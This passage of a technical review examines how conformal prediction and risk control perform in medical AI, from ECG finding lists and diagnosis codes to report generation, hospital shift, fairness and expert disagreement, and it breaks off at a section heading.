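*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is a benchmark of screening for eye diseases. Before conformal calibration, one model's prediction sets contained the truth at most 0.2% of the time. Calibration brought coverage close to the target, but the paper warns that better coverage alone does not establish clinical utility.

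### One electrocardiogram, from scores to report

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, limit the average share of findings that a list omits. They used PTB-XL, a public archive of 21,799 ten-second electrocardiograms from 18,869 patients, with 23 possible findings. With limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, their standard version missed an average of 5.4%, 10.0% and 20.1% of the findings, and its lists contained an average of 4.1, 2.9 and 2.0 findings. They correctly describe the guarantee as a limit on expected missed findings, not a promise that a list is complete.

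Recording 14534 shows what a doctor would get at the 10% limit. Cardiologists had given it four labels. A neural network first assigns a probability to each of the 23 findings, and the standard version then lists every finding with a probability of at least 0.236. For this recording it lists seven, including both complete and incomplete block of the heart's right bundle branch, which can't both be correct.

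A refined version then looks up the ten most similar recordings in the training data. A finding's support, between 0 and 1, is high if many of these recordings have it and if they closely resemble the new one. The score is

(1 − probability) + 0.8 × (1 − support),

and the list includes every finding that scores at most 1.480. Rearranging this gives the probability that each finding needs:

| Finding | In the cardiologists' labels | Similar recordings with it | Probability needed | In the final list |
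|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack pattern, front wall | yes | 8 of 10 | none | yes |
| Complete right bundle branch block | yes | 10 of 10 | none | yes |
| Block in a branch of the left bundle | yes | 9 of 10 | none | yes |
| Atrioventricular block | yes | 3 of 10 | 0.09 | yes |
| Heart attack pattern, side wall | no | 1 of 10 | 0.24 | yes |
| Incomplete right bundle branch block | no | at most 1 | 0.24 to 0.32 | no |
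| Thickened right ventricle | no | at most 1 | 0.24 to 0.32 | no |

The thresholds explain the entries for the last two findings, which both passed the first rule and failed the second. Any finding with support of at least 0.4 is listed, even if the network gives it a probability of zero.

A small language model then turns the five remaining findings into a few lines of prose. A separate program rejects the text if it contains an invented measurement or a diagnosis that isn't on the list. After two rejections, the doctor gets the plain list instead. In this case the doctor would see five findings, four of them real, and the prose would not show that the false one had the weakest support.

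As Pham and colleagues describe it, the program checks for added diagnoses but not for omitted ones. A text that left out the atrioventricular block would pass, and the limit on missed findings would then no longer apply to what the doctor reads. Checking that every listed finding appears in the text would fix this.

The average also does not show the difference between healthy and ill patients. "Normal" is one of the 23 findings and applies to 44% of the test recordings. The network recognised 93.6% of these recordings as normal at a stricter cut-off than 0.236, so it misses at most 6.4% of them here. If "normal" is their only label, these recordings account for at most 2.8 of the 10 percentage points. The network then misses, on average, at least 12.8% of the findings in each of the remaining recordings.

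Rare findings have even less protection. Eight test recordings had Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern, a sign of an extra electrical pathway in the heart. Missing all eight would raise the average loss by at most 0.4 points. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that some missed findings matter more than others but leave separate limits to future work.

The refinement itself adds little. At the 10% limit, it shortened the average list from 2.92 to 2.86 findings, while the missed share rose from 10.0% to 10.2%.

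### Diagnosis codes

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has thousands of entries. *THCM-CAL* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) predicts a list of all the codes for a patient's next admission from earlier admissions. The researchers report coverage of 90.06% on MIMIC-III and 89.73% on MIMIC-IV, two public archives from a Boston hospital. Coverage here is the share of true codes that the predicted lists included, pooled over patients, so a patient with 20 codes counts twenty times as much as a patient with one.

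Zhang and colleagues describe guarantees for each code and thresholds that adapt to each label, but their published algorithm uses a single threshold for all codes, which doesn't guarantee coverage for rare ones. Their coverage figures are also averages over all stages of training, so they don't show the finished model's coverage.

Zhang and colleagues give the size of the sets as a "mean interval width" of 0.109 and 0.082, not as a number of codes. The model's 20 highest-ranked codes included only 33% of the true codes in MIMIC-III and 46% in MIMIC-IV, so a set containing 90% of them would need many more than 20 codes.

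They also report that conformal calibration raised the share of correct codes among the top ten from 26.0% to 30.0% in MIMIC-III. A single threshold can't do this, because it cuts off the ranking without changing the order. The gain probably comes from a difference between training runs.

Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) address rare codes directly in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, but they predict only the main diagnosis at discharge. Each patient has one true label, so coverage has its ordinary meaning. Their hardest test has 1,054 ICD codes and 1,000 calibration patients. On average, only 313 of the codes occur among those patients, and about 17 codes occur ten times or more.

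Their method gives a code its own threshold if it has at least ten calibration patients. Otherwise the code shares a threshold with related diagnoses, such as those affecting the same body system. These are the results at 90% confidence, with coverage averaged over codes so that each counts equally:

| Method | Average coverage per code | Codes in the average list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 61.7% | 27.9 |
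| Separate threshold for each code | 23.7% | 21.4 |
| Shared thresholds by severity | 64.0% | 33.9 |
| Shared thresholds by body system | 67.0% | 67.8 |

Sharing thresholds by body system gained about five percentage points over the ordinary method but made the lists more than twice as long. The average includes codes with no test patients, which may lower all four figures.

The 23.7% for separate thresholds comes from how the program handled missing data, not from a failure of class-conditional coverage. At 90% confidence, a valid method must always list any code with fewer than nine calibration patients. The program instead left out codes with no calibration patients. For codes with a few, it apparently used their highest score as the threshold, which gives coverage of 50% with one patient and 67% with two. The reported average of 62.6% for codes with one to nine patients is consistent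 with this. A valid version would have had high coverage, but its lists of roughly a thousand codes would have been too long to be useful.

A shared threshold guarantees coverage for the group as a whole, but not for a rare disease within it. In an example from Papaioannou and colleagues, rheumatic chorea accounts for 3 of the 32 patients in its group (9.4%), so a program could miss every case of chorea and still reach 90% coverage for the group.

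A method can also achieve high coverage of a disease by always listing it. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) classifies people as healthy or as having Parkinson's disease or atypical parkinsonism. Replacing single labels with conformal sets raised the number of atypical patients whose true diagnosis was included from 53 to 503 out of 513, while the average set grew from 1 to 1.85 labels. Under another tested policy, every set contained Parkinson's disease, so the policy covered 100% of Parkinson's patients but did not rule the disease out for anyone.

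### Facts and omissions in medical text

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) uses language models to extract facts such as drug names and X-ray findings. To limit the share of accepted facts that are wrong, the program accepts only those above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. The paper's tables also report "coverage", which for the radiology reports matches the share of correct facts that the program keeps.

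On 1,000 US drug labels, GPT-4.1 was wrong about only 2.3% of the facts, so the program could accept nearly all of them within a 5% error limit. But the sections of the labels differed greatly, and with a separate threshold for each, the program rejected 60% of the facts about drug interactions and all of those about use in children. On 100 radiology reports, it had to reject every fact to meet the 5% limit. At 10%, it rejected 59% of GPT-4.1's facts and 20% of those from another model, Llama 4 Maverick. The two models extracted facts about equally well, but Llama's confidence distinguished right from wrong facts better.

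Shrestha and Kim attribute the contrast between the two kinds of document to their structure, since drug labels follow a standard format and radiology reports are terse and full of hedges. That is plausible, but the stricter marking of radiology reports may also explain some of the contrast. A fact from a radiology report had to match a physician's annotation exactly in wording and category, whereas another language model judged the facts from drug labels.

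Shrestha and Kim's guarantee that at least 90% of accepted facts are correct did not hold on the radiology reports, where they measured 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama. For Llama, about 137 of roughly 1,050 accepted facts were wrong, compared with the 105 that the limit allows. Their rule chooses the lowest threshold at which the error share on the calibration data is within the limit, with no margin for chance variation. Limiting the share of false items requires a correction such as the one in Learn then Test.

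*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses that correction for one of its two guarantees on summaries of medical documents. The first limits the probability that a summary contains any invented statement that the program fails to flag. The second limits the average share of important omissions that the program fails to point out, with 95% confidence in the calibration. Both limits were 15%. Across five document collections, the measured rates were 5.7% to 12.8% for invented statements and 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions.

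The first set of rates is lower than conformal risk control usually gives. A likely reason is that many sentences have the same average rating, because a language model rates each sentence five times on a three-point scale and the average can take only eleven values.

Finding invented statements took little effort, since the program flagged 8% to 24% of the summary sentences. Finding omissions was much harder. For hospital discharge summaries, the program marked an average of 236 source sentences per patient, or 66% of the record, so a summary would save little time for a doctor who had to reread them all.

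Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees apply to errors as GPT-5 labelled them. They also compared the program with clinicians on 46 documents, and it flagged 88% of the invented sentences that the clinicians had found.

### Drafted X-ray reports

The second part of *CONRep* concerns whole reports. MedGemma drafts a report, and BiomedCLIP measures how similar the draft is to the X-ray. Elyassirad and colleagues report coverage of 93.9%, 89.0% and 81.5% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%.

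These figures do not measure whether the drafts are correct. The calibration treats every draft as a good match for its image and sets the threshold so that 95% of drafts pass, so about 95% would pass even if every draft were wrong. The similarity score is still somewhat informative, because drafts that passed were closer to the radiologists' own text than those that failed. But the paper is wrong to call this a coverage guarantee "aggregated across all findings", because the calculation does not use any findings.

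*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) tested a more meaningful guarantee, that the prediction set contains at least one acceptable draft report. A language model writes ten drafts for each X-ray. Earlier studies often defined "acceptable" with CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from a draft and compares them with those in the original report. In this study, radiologists also judged 970 drafts for 97 X-rays against the images.

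CheXbert's scores did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgements (−0.13), while a measure that counts clinically significant errors had a correlation of 0.70. The original reports are an imperfect standard for judging drafts, because the radiologists found 30 of the 97 originals unacceptable too.

When Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated on CheXbert with a target of 70%, one method's sets contained a draft acceptable to the radiologists for 67% to 68% of X-rays, using about five drafts. Another method reached 75% to 76%, but its sets included nearly all ten drafts. When they calibrated on the radiologists' judgements instead, the most stable version reached 73% with an average of 8.6 drafts. Writing a report would take a radiologist less time than reading eight or nine drafts to find a good one.

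### How the studies divided their data

Records from the same patient tend to be similar, so a classifier trained on some of a patient's X-rays may score that patient's other X-rays more accurately than a new patient's. If the calibration and test sets both include patients from the training data, coverage looks right in the test, but the threshold is too strict for new patients and their prediction sets omit too many correct labels.

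| Task | What the target counts | Calibration data | Division of the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheters on X-rays | one answer about one finding | about 3,000 images | by patient |
| Ten findings on X-rays | one answer about one finding | about 900 images | random, with no stated separation of patients |
| Electrocardiograms | average share of findings missed | about 2,200 recordings | by patient |
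| All diagnosis codes | true codes, pooled over patients | about 720 and 1,750 patients | by patient |
| Main diagnosis | one code per patient | 1,000 patients | one visit per patient |
| Facts in radiology reports | accepted facts that are wrong | half the facts from 100 reports | by fact |
| Medical summaries | two separate error rates | 86 to 350 documents | by document |
| Drafted X-ray reports | at least one acceptable draft | 196 X-rays, or 77 judged by radiologists | by X-ray study |

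The division by fact is the weakest because facts from one report can be on both sides, so the test doesn't show how the threshold works on a new report. Facts drawn from only 100 reports also provide much less independent evidence than the same number of facts from separate reports would. Bedi and colleagues, in contrast, searched for repeat patients and found them in at most 1.2% of documents, and removing them hardly changed the results. For the ten X-ray findings, the models were already trained, so repeat patients would mainly reduce the amount of independent evidence.

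Even with a clean division by patient, the calibration data may influence the score function, which violates an assumption of the coverage theorem. Pham and colleagues chose the weight of 0.8 in their refined score by comparing list lengths on the calibration recordings. Zhang and colleagues calibrated on their validation set, which developers normally also use to decide when to stop training. The effect is probably small with thousands of recordings, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

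### Diagnosis lists from language models

Conformal studies of medical language models have mostly used multiple-choice questions, where one option is correct. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), for example, sets a 90% target and calibrates on 30% of the questions in each data set. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested the models Qwen and Jais and found coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings.

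The sets were nevertheless large. With a 90% target, Qwen's sets held on average 63% of the options for English questions and 78% for Arabic ones. For Jais, the figures were 86% and 89%. Sets chosen at random would need to hold 90% of the options to meet the same target. When Qwen's set had only one option, that option was right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic, so a doctor should not read "90%" as the reliability of a single answer.

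Listing possible diagnoses is a harder test than choosing from a fixed set of labels, because the options are open-ended and one disease can have several names. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) provides data for such a test from 302 published cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It converts the physicians' written diagnoses into standard medical concepts, so that synonyms count as one. Each case has 2 to 19 target concepts, with a median of 8.

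These targets combine the final diagnosis with the alternatives that the physicians considered, so they are not a true set of labels for the patient's diseases. A developer who calibrated for containment on these cases would guarantee that the model's list includes every diagnosis the physicians considered, including those they rejected. The developer would have to calibrate on the final diagnosis alone to guarantee that the list includes what the patient actually had.

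## Tests across hospitals, patient groups and expert opinions

In most of the studies so far, the calibration and test cases came from the same archive. A hospital that installs a program built elsewhere may have different patients, equipment and record-keeping, so coverage may fall below the target. Coverage can also fall short by chance, so the first step is to work out how large a shortfall chance alone can produce.

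### Shortfalls that chance can explain

In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) sorted images of single blood cells into nine types. With a 95% target, the prediction sets contained the correct type for 94.2% of 3,205 test images, which means about 186 misses instead of the expected 160.

The shortfall of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance, given the random variation in both the test images and the calibration set. If the 3,205 test images are independent, they contribute a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 3,205), or 0.39 points. The threshold was set on 1,282 calibration images, and by the Beta distribution given earlier, coverage varies between calibration sets of that size with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. Together the two sources give a standard error of √(0.39² + 0.61²), or 0.72 points, so the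 shortfall is 1.1 standard errors, compared with 2.1 if only the variation in test images is counted.

The images are not independent either, because cells from one patient share a disease and a smear, and the test images came from only 16 patients and the calibration images from about six. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between misses on images from the same patient. With 200 images per patient and an assumed ρ of just 0.05, the variance grows elevenfold, and the 3,205 images give about as much information as 290 independent ones. The combined standard error rises to about 2.4 points. The study therefore gives no real evidence that the method failed, and a result of exactly 95% would have been equally weak evidence that it worked. Mehmood and colleagues sensibly report the shortfall without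 claiming that the method worked or failed.

Most of the misses were also fairly harmless, because they were empty sets, which a laboratory can send to a person for review. Nearly 5% of images had an empty set. No set contained more than one label, and the classifier's first choice was right for about 99% of images, so at most about 1% of images had a wrong label in their set. A 95% target makes a classifier this accurate discard correct answers, so a 99% target would have suited it better.

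### How a new hospital breaks exchangeability

If a new scanner produces darker images, the classifier may give the correct finding a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.70. The threshold was set on the old scanner's images, so the prediction set omits the correct finding more often.

Coverage can fall when the mix of diagnoses changes, even if each disease looks the same as before. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 96% of patients with indigestion and 70% of those with appendicitis. Coverage is 93.4% in a clinic where one patient in ten has appendicitis and the rest have indigestion, but 83% in an emergency department where half have each.

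A hospital's coding habits affect which labels count as true. If one hospital records heart failure whenever a doctor mentions it and another records it only when a doctor treats it, two identical patients can have different true label sets.

Statisticians distinguish these changes by what stays the same. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same recorded details still have the same chance of each diagnosis. In label shift, the frequency of each diagnosis changes, but patients with a given diagnosis look the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between details and diagnoses changes, for example when staff start coding diagnoses differently.

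Class-conditional calibration already handles label shift. In the appendicitis example, its separate thresholds would keep each disease's coverage at its target in both places. The other two kinds of shift need different methods.

### Giving some calibration patients more weight

Under covariate shift, a hospital can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble its own. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that this restores the coverage guarantee if the weights are right. The weight w(x) is the frequency of patients with details x at the new hospital divided by their frequency at the old one. Calibration patient i then counts for

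w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x describes the new patient, who counts for w(x) over the same total and gets an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated share reaches 1 − α. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose 20% of patients at the old hospital are over 65, compared with 60% at the new one, and age is the only difference. An older patient gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a younger one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Suppose also that four of the 19 calibration patients from the first section were over 65, with scores of 0.37, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.81. The weights of all 19 then add up to 19.5.

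For a younger new patient, the total weight is 20, so the weights up to the threshold have to add up to at least 90% of that, or 18. The weights up to a score of 0.60 add up to only 16.5, so the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.81. For an older new patient, the total weight is 22.5, and 90% of that is 20.25, which is more than the combined weight of all 19 calibration patients. The threshold is therefore infinite, and every older patient gets a set with all three diagnoses.

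The weights have this effect because a few older patients now represent most of the new hospital. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 9.6 here, about half the original 19. Tibshirani and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, average coverage was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with an artificial one. The correct weights raised it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between random splits.

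The method needs three things:

- The relation between patients' details and their diagnoses must be the same in both places. A hospital can't check this without labelled patients of its own.
- The user must know or estimate the weights. Unlabelled records from both hospitals are enough for an estimate, and a constant error in all the weights cancels out.
- Every kind of patient at the new hospital must also occur at the old one. If a new scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration set, no weighting can help.

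Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the equivalent method for label shift, which weights calibration patients by ratios of label frequencies. If appendicitis rises from 10% of patients to 50%, each calibration patient with appendicitis gets a weight of 5. The user must therefore know how common each diagnosis is at the new hospital. This is harder in multi-label problems because a method that gives each patient a single score requires the frequency of every combination of diagnoses.

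### Moving programs between intensive care units

Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested weighting on US intensive care records. They trained and calibrated a model at one hospital, applied it at another, and repeated this for every pair of hospitals. The weights came from a second classifier that estimated which of the two hospitals a patient came from, so the method needed no labels from the new hospital. The target coverage was 90%.

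| Task | Hospitals | Tests below target, unweighted | Weighted | Average set, unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient dies | 16 | 63% | 5% | 1.31 of 2 answers | 1.64 |
| Which of eight conditions apply | 7 | 78% | 27% | 4.85 of 8 labels | 6.81 |
| Remaining days in intensive care | 15 | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days wide | 34.0 |

The share of tests below the 90% target slightly overstates the effect of the shift, because some pairs would fall just below the target even without one. But the worst shortfalls for deaths and length of stay were about 30 percentage points, which is far too large to be due to chance. Weighting clearly raised coverage.

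It did so, but its predictions were often very broad. When no empty sets were allowed in the first task, the share of patients whose set included both death and survival rose from 31% to 64%. In the third task, the average interval was 34 days wide, although the median stay in intensive care was 2.3 days. In the only multi-label task, which covered eight conditions, the sets often included all eight.

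The hospitals differed so much that a classifier could tell them apart with an average score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When hospitals overlap this little, weighting relies mostly on a few calibration patients and often gives new patients very large prediction sets, like those of the older patients in the example.

Correcting for covariate shift mostly restored coverage, but that doesn't establish Tuwani and Beam's conclusion that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals. Very large sets contain the truth whatever kind of shift has occurred, so set size may partly explain the restored coverage. A better test would compare the weighted sets with unweighted ones enlarged to the same average size. They acknowledge that other kinds of shift may explain the poor results for the eight conditions. Small calibration samples may also have contributed, since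 a hospital needed only a little over 100 admissions to qualify for that task, and just 30% of its patients were used for calibration.

A threshold can also appear to transfer well because the test was too easy. Mehmood and colleagues applied their blood-cell thresholds unchanged to 2,000 images from another collection. These images came from healthy people, so the researchers first removed the three cell types the collection lacked, including the two kinds of leukaemia cell, from the possible answers and rescaled the remaining probabilities. Coverage was 94.1%, against a target of 95%, and they conclude that the scores are portable even though accuracy fell from 99% to 94%. But the rescaling, which a laboratory testing for leukaemia couldn't do because it can't rule out leukaemia cells in advance, raises the probability of the correct type and may have hidden a loss of coverage.

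### When the true answer is not on the list

Weighting also can't help if a patient has a disease that the program wasn't trained to recognize. TRUECAM, which distinguishes two types of lung cancer on microscope slides, addresses this problem by rejecting unfamiliar slides. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in June 2026, but the figures below are from the preprint by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*.

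TRUECAM uses a neural network designed to keep dissimilar images far apart in its internal representation. It ignores regions of the slide that don't help distinguish the two cancers, scores how unfamiliar each slide is, and makes conformal prediction sets for the slides it accepts. A set that contains both cancers counts as an abstention, and a pathologist decides.

The researchers mixed lung cancer patients with an equal number of patients who had cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, eye or uterus. Without screening to exclude the second group, coverage was 47.8%, about half the intended 95%. The conformal step worked as designed for the lung patients, whose sets contained the right answer about 95% of the time, but the sets could never contain it for the others because their cancers were not among the possible answers.

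Coverage returned to about 95% as the screening caught nearly all the foreign slides. But catching 99% of them also meant rejecting 39% of the real lung cancers, which pathologists would have to handle without prediction sets. Out of 100 lung patients and 100 others, the program would accept 61 of the lung patients and 1 of the others. If the sets are right for 95% of the accepted lung patients and wrong for the other patient, overall coverage is 93.5%.

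TRUECAM can reject fewer lung cases by using conformal risk control to compensate for the foreign slides that get through. It recalibrates on a mixture that includes such slides, which makes the sets for lung patients larger. Recalibration kept coverage close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures. It can't reach 95% if more than 5% of the accepted slides are foreign, because even listing both cancers for every slide would miss the foreign ones. It also assumes that the foreign slides used for calibration resemble those that will arrive later, which a hospital can't be sure of.

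The researchers also took the network trained on one collection of lung slides, calibrated it on 100 patients from a second collection, and tested it on that collection's other 316 patients. Coverage met the target at all three error levels tested. For a hospital that can label a hundred or more of its own cases, recalibration is simpler than weighting and needs no assumption about what has changed. With 100 cases, though, the coverage of any one calibration is still uncertain by about two points at a 95% target.

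*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) used the prediction sets themselves to detect unreliable answers. The researchers trained their program on 7,788 prostate biopsies from 1,192 men. With conformal prediction, 1 of 794 predictions about the presence of cancer was wrong, compared with 14 without it. This is a large improvement, but a set that leaves the answer open can't be wrong, so the number of undecided biopsies matters just as much.

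### Coverage by ethnicity, age and sex

Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, proposed conformal prediction as a measure of fairness. They classified skin lesions in two collections:

| Patients | Images | Classes | Calibration images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Caucasian | 23,254 | 8 | 1,488 | 4,654 |
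| Asian | 12,209 | 12 | 985 | 1,274 |

With an 80% target, the average gap between intended and observed coverage was 0.08 percentage points in the first collection and 0.02 in the second. These small gaps are little evidence of fairness, because each collection had its own threshold, so unequal performance would appear in the size of the sets rather than in their coverage. Most sets in the first collection had one or two labels, while most in the second had several, but the second also had more classes.

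The reported gaps are also too small to come from an ordinary test. With 1,274 images, the standard error at 80% coverage is 1.1 points, and a single image changes coverage by 0.08 points. The researchers may have measured coverage on the same images used to set the thresholds, or defined the gap differently.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues report, by age and sex, how often the correct label was one of the two most probable labels in the set. In the first collection, this rate was between 80% and 100% for both men and women in all three age bands (under 30, 30 to 60, and over 60). The text gives neither the number of patients in these groups nor their coverage. Some groups must have been tiny, because the collection had only 239 images of dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, and about 48 of them were in the test set. Divided by sex and age band, that leaves an average of eight images per group,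 and in a group of eight, one image changes the result by 12.5 percentage points.

Tuwani and Beam report the size of each ethnic group among their 73,718 patients: 56,973 Caucasians, 7,982 African Americans, 2,937 Hispanics, 1,174 Asians, 413 Native Americans and 4,239 of unknown ethnicity. When predicting deaths at a new hospital, the unweighted method reached 90% coverage in only one of these six groups, and weighting raised this to five. For the eight conditions, weighting raised the number of groups from none to four. For length of stay, even the weighted method fell short of 90%. The weights corrected only for differences between hospitals, so the gains for ethnic groups probably came partly from the larger prediction sets that weighting produced.

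TRUECAM narrowed the difference in average set size between racial groups by 42% in one collection and 27% in the other, at 90% confidence. Groups with the same average set size can still have different coverage, so a fairness test should report set size, coverage and the number of patients for each group. With 100 patients in a group and a 90% target, the standard error of coverage is three percentage points, so the test can detect only large differences.

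### Cervical smears read by four experts

All these tests assume that the recorded label is correct. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when experts disagree about the label. The study used 301 cervical smears from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. An AI model selected small regions, or tiles, from each smear, and experts with at least 16 years of experience labelled them. The four classes were normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and artefact.

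Four experts labelled all 438 test tiles, which came from 25 smears. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers compared the prediction sets with the experts' majority label and with the full set of labels the four gave.

They tested three neural networks and three conformal methods. These use the simple score of one minus the probability, the running total mentioned in the first section, and a running total with a penalty for long sets. These are the ranges over the three networks at 95% confidence:

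| Measure | One minus probability | Running total | Running total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets containing the majority label | 89–93% | 94–96% | 97–98% |
| Average number of labels | 1.6–1.9 | 2.1–2.3 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Listed labels that an expert had given | 77–82% | 68–73% | 63–69% |
| Experts' labels that the set included | 68–72% | 75–77% | 78–79% |
| Sets identical to the experts' set | 32–34% | 26–29% | 18–27% |

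Hagos and colleagues conclude that the usual coverage figures overstate performance. This is true if a doctor reads the set as a list of the diagnoses that experts would consider, because it includes many labels that no expert chose and misses at least a fifth of those that one or more did. But the methods were designed only to include a single label, and they did that fairly well. The study also has no human benchmark. The experts agreed so little that a second panel of four might often fail to reproduce the first panel's set too.

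At 80% confidence, the simplest method included the majority label for only 68% to 71% of tiles, a shortfall the paper doesn't stress. If the tiles are independent, the standard error is 2.2 points, including random variation in the calibration set, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 9 to 12 points. The case mix had changed, with high-grade tiles making up 3.6% of the calibration set and 8.9% of the test set. But the change across all four classes could lower coverage by at most 8.3 points, and only if the prediction sets missed the majority label for every high-grade and artefact tile and for no others. The test smears probably differed in other ways too, perhaps because all four experts had labelled them. The running-total methods stayed above 80%, but they always include the label that crosses the threshold, which gives them extra coverage and could hide the same problem.

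The researchers also asked whether larger sets indicate ambiguous tiles. They report that the number of labels in the set equalled the number of different labels the experts gave for 58% to 93% of tiles, depending on the method and network. This comparison only counts labels, so a set with "high-grade" and "artefact" would match experts who were divided between "normal" and "low-grade".

These figures may also be too high. The second and third percentages in the lower half of the table are the share of listed labels that experts gave and the share of experts' labels that were listed. The two are equal for any tile where the set and the experts' set are the same size. For one network with the simplest method, they averaged 80% and 70%, yet sizes reportedly differed for only 15% of tiles. To produce that 10-point gap, nearly all of those tiles would need one label in the set and at least three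 from the experts, which seems unlikely.

The sets were worse at signalling unfamiliar images. When the researchers added random noise to the tiles, the sets grew for only one of the three networks. When they used images of bone marrow, which contain no cervical cells, the sets grew for only one network, a different one. A network can give a wrong label high confidence when an image is unlike anything in its training data, and the conformal method then produces a small set. A hospital therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar images, such as the one in TRUECAM.

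### What coverage can mean when experts disagree

Suppose two experts call a tile normal, one calls it low-grade and one calls it high-grade, and the prediction set is {normal, low-grade}. Whether the set is correct depends on what the developer chose to cover.

| Target | Result for this tile | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| The majority label | correct | ordinary method |
| The label of an expert chosen at random | correct for three experts out of four | limit on the share of votes missed |
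| Every label that any expert gave | wrong | score of the worst-fitting expert label |

Coverage is usually measured against the majority opinion, so a program could omit every high-grade abnormality that only a minority of experts saw and still have perfect coverage.

The second target gives minority opinions influence in proportion to their share of the votes. The developer can apply conformal risk control with the share of expert votes outside the set as the loss, which is 1/4 for this tile. If the average loss is at most 10%, the set contains a randomly chosen expert's label at least 90% of the time. Alternatively, the developer can draw one expert's label at random for each calibration case and use the ordinary method. Repeating the draw and averaging the p-values makes the result depend less on chance, but it weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, by the argument about averages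 in the section on benchmarks. Calibrating on an archive in which one doctor read each case already gives this kind of coverage, as long as cases reached the doctors at random.

The third target is containment, applied to the experts' labels instead of a patient's several diseases. It suits screening, where one expert's suspicion of a serious abnormality may justify another test. But one careless expert can make the sets much larger, and adding experts makes the target harder to meet. The target also requires several opinions on every calibration case. In the cervical study, the six experts had each labelled half of the tiles on average, and only the test smears had a complete panel of four.

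In multi-label work, experts can disagree about each finding separately, so these targets apply to whole label sets. For example, one radiologist may report {effusion} and another {effusion, pneumonia}. Taking a majority vote on each finding can produce a combination that no radiologist reported. Drawing one radiologist's complete report at random avoids this.

None of the three targets is coverage of the patient's actual disease. If the sets contain the majority label for 95% of patients and the majority is wrong for 10%, the sets are only certain to contain the true disease for 85%. The cervical study also excluded 1,206 of its 7,119 tiles because no two experts agreed on a label, so its coverage figures don't apply to the tiles hardest to read. Researchers would need an independent reference, such as a biopsy, to find out how often the majority is wrong.

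## Experiments with people who use prediction sets

A prediction set can contain the right diagnosis without helping the doctor, who still has to choose from it. To find out whether sets improve people's decisions, researchers have to show sets to some people, give others different help or none, and compare the groups' answers.

A brief search of research databases and the web found no experiments in which clinicians used conformal prediction sets, whether each patient had one true label or several. The experiments it did find recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and every case had exactly one right answer.

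### Sets compared with three fixed suggestions

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 people and registered their main comparisons in advance. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some got no help, some got the classifier's three most probable labels, and some got conformal sets. The conformal sets had about the same coverage as the three-label lists but were shorter, averaging 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 labels on the three tasks.

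People with conformal sets were the most accurate on every task. On the Reddit comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, versus 55.4% for people with three suggestions. Across the tasks, they beat people with three suggestions by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of individual scores, and people without help by 0.8 to 1.0. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. People with sets were clearly the fastest at classifying names, but people without help were fastest on the comments.

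The same comments show that prediction sets can have high coverage without being very useful. The sets contained the right emotion for 91.8% of the comments, but for at least 32.7% of the comments people chose a wrong emotion even though the right one was in the set. The classifier's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting it. The same was true for the names, but on the photographs people were more accurate than the classifier even without help.

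The trial doesn't show whether people benefited because the sets were shorter on average or because their length varied with the classifier's uncertainty. A fixed list of two labels might have worked as well. The sets helped most when they contained a single label, which left people nothing to choose between. People without help made more mistakes on the cases that had long sets, so longer sets do indicate cases that people will find difficult.

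### Long sets

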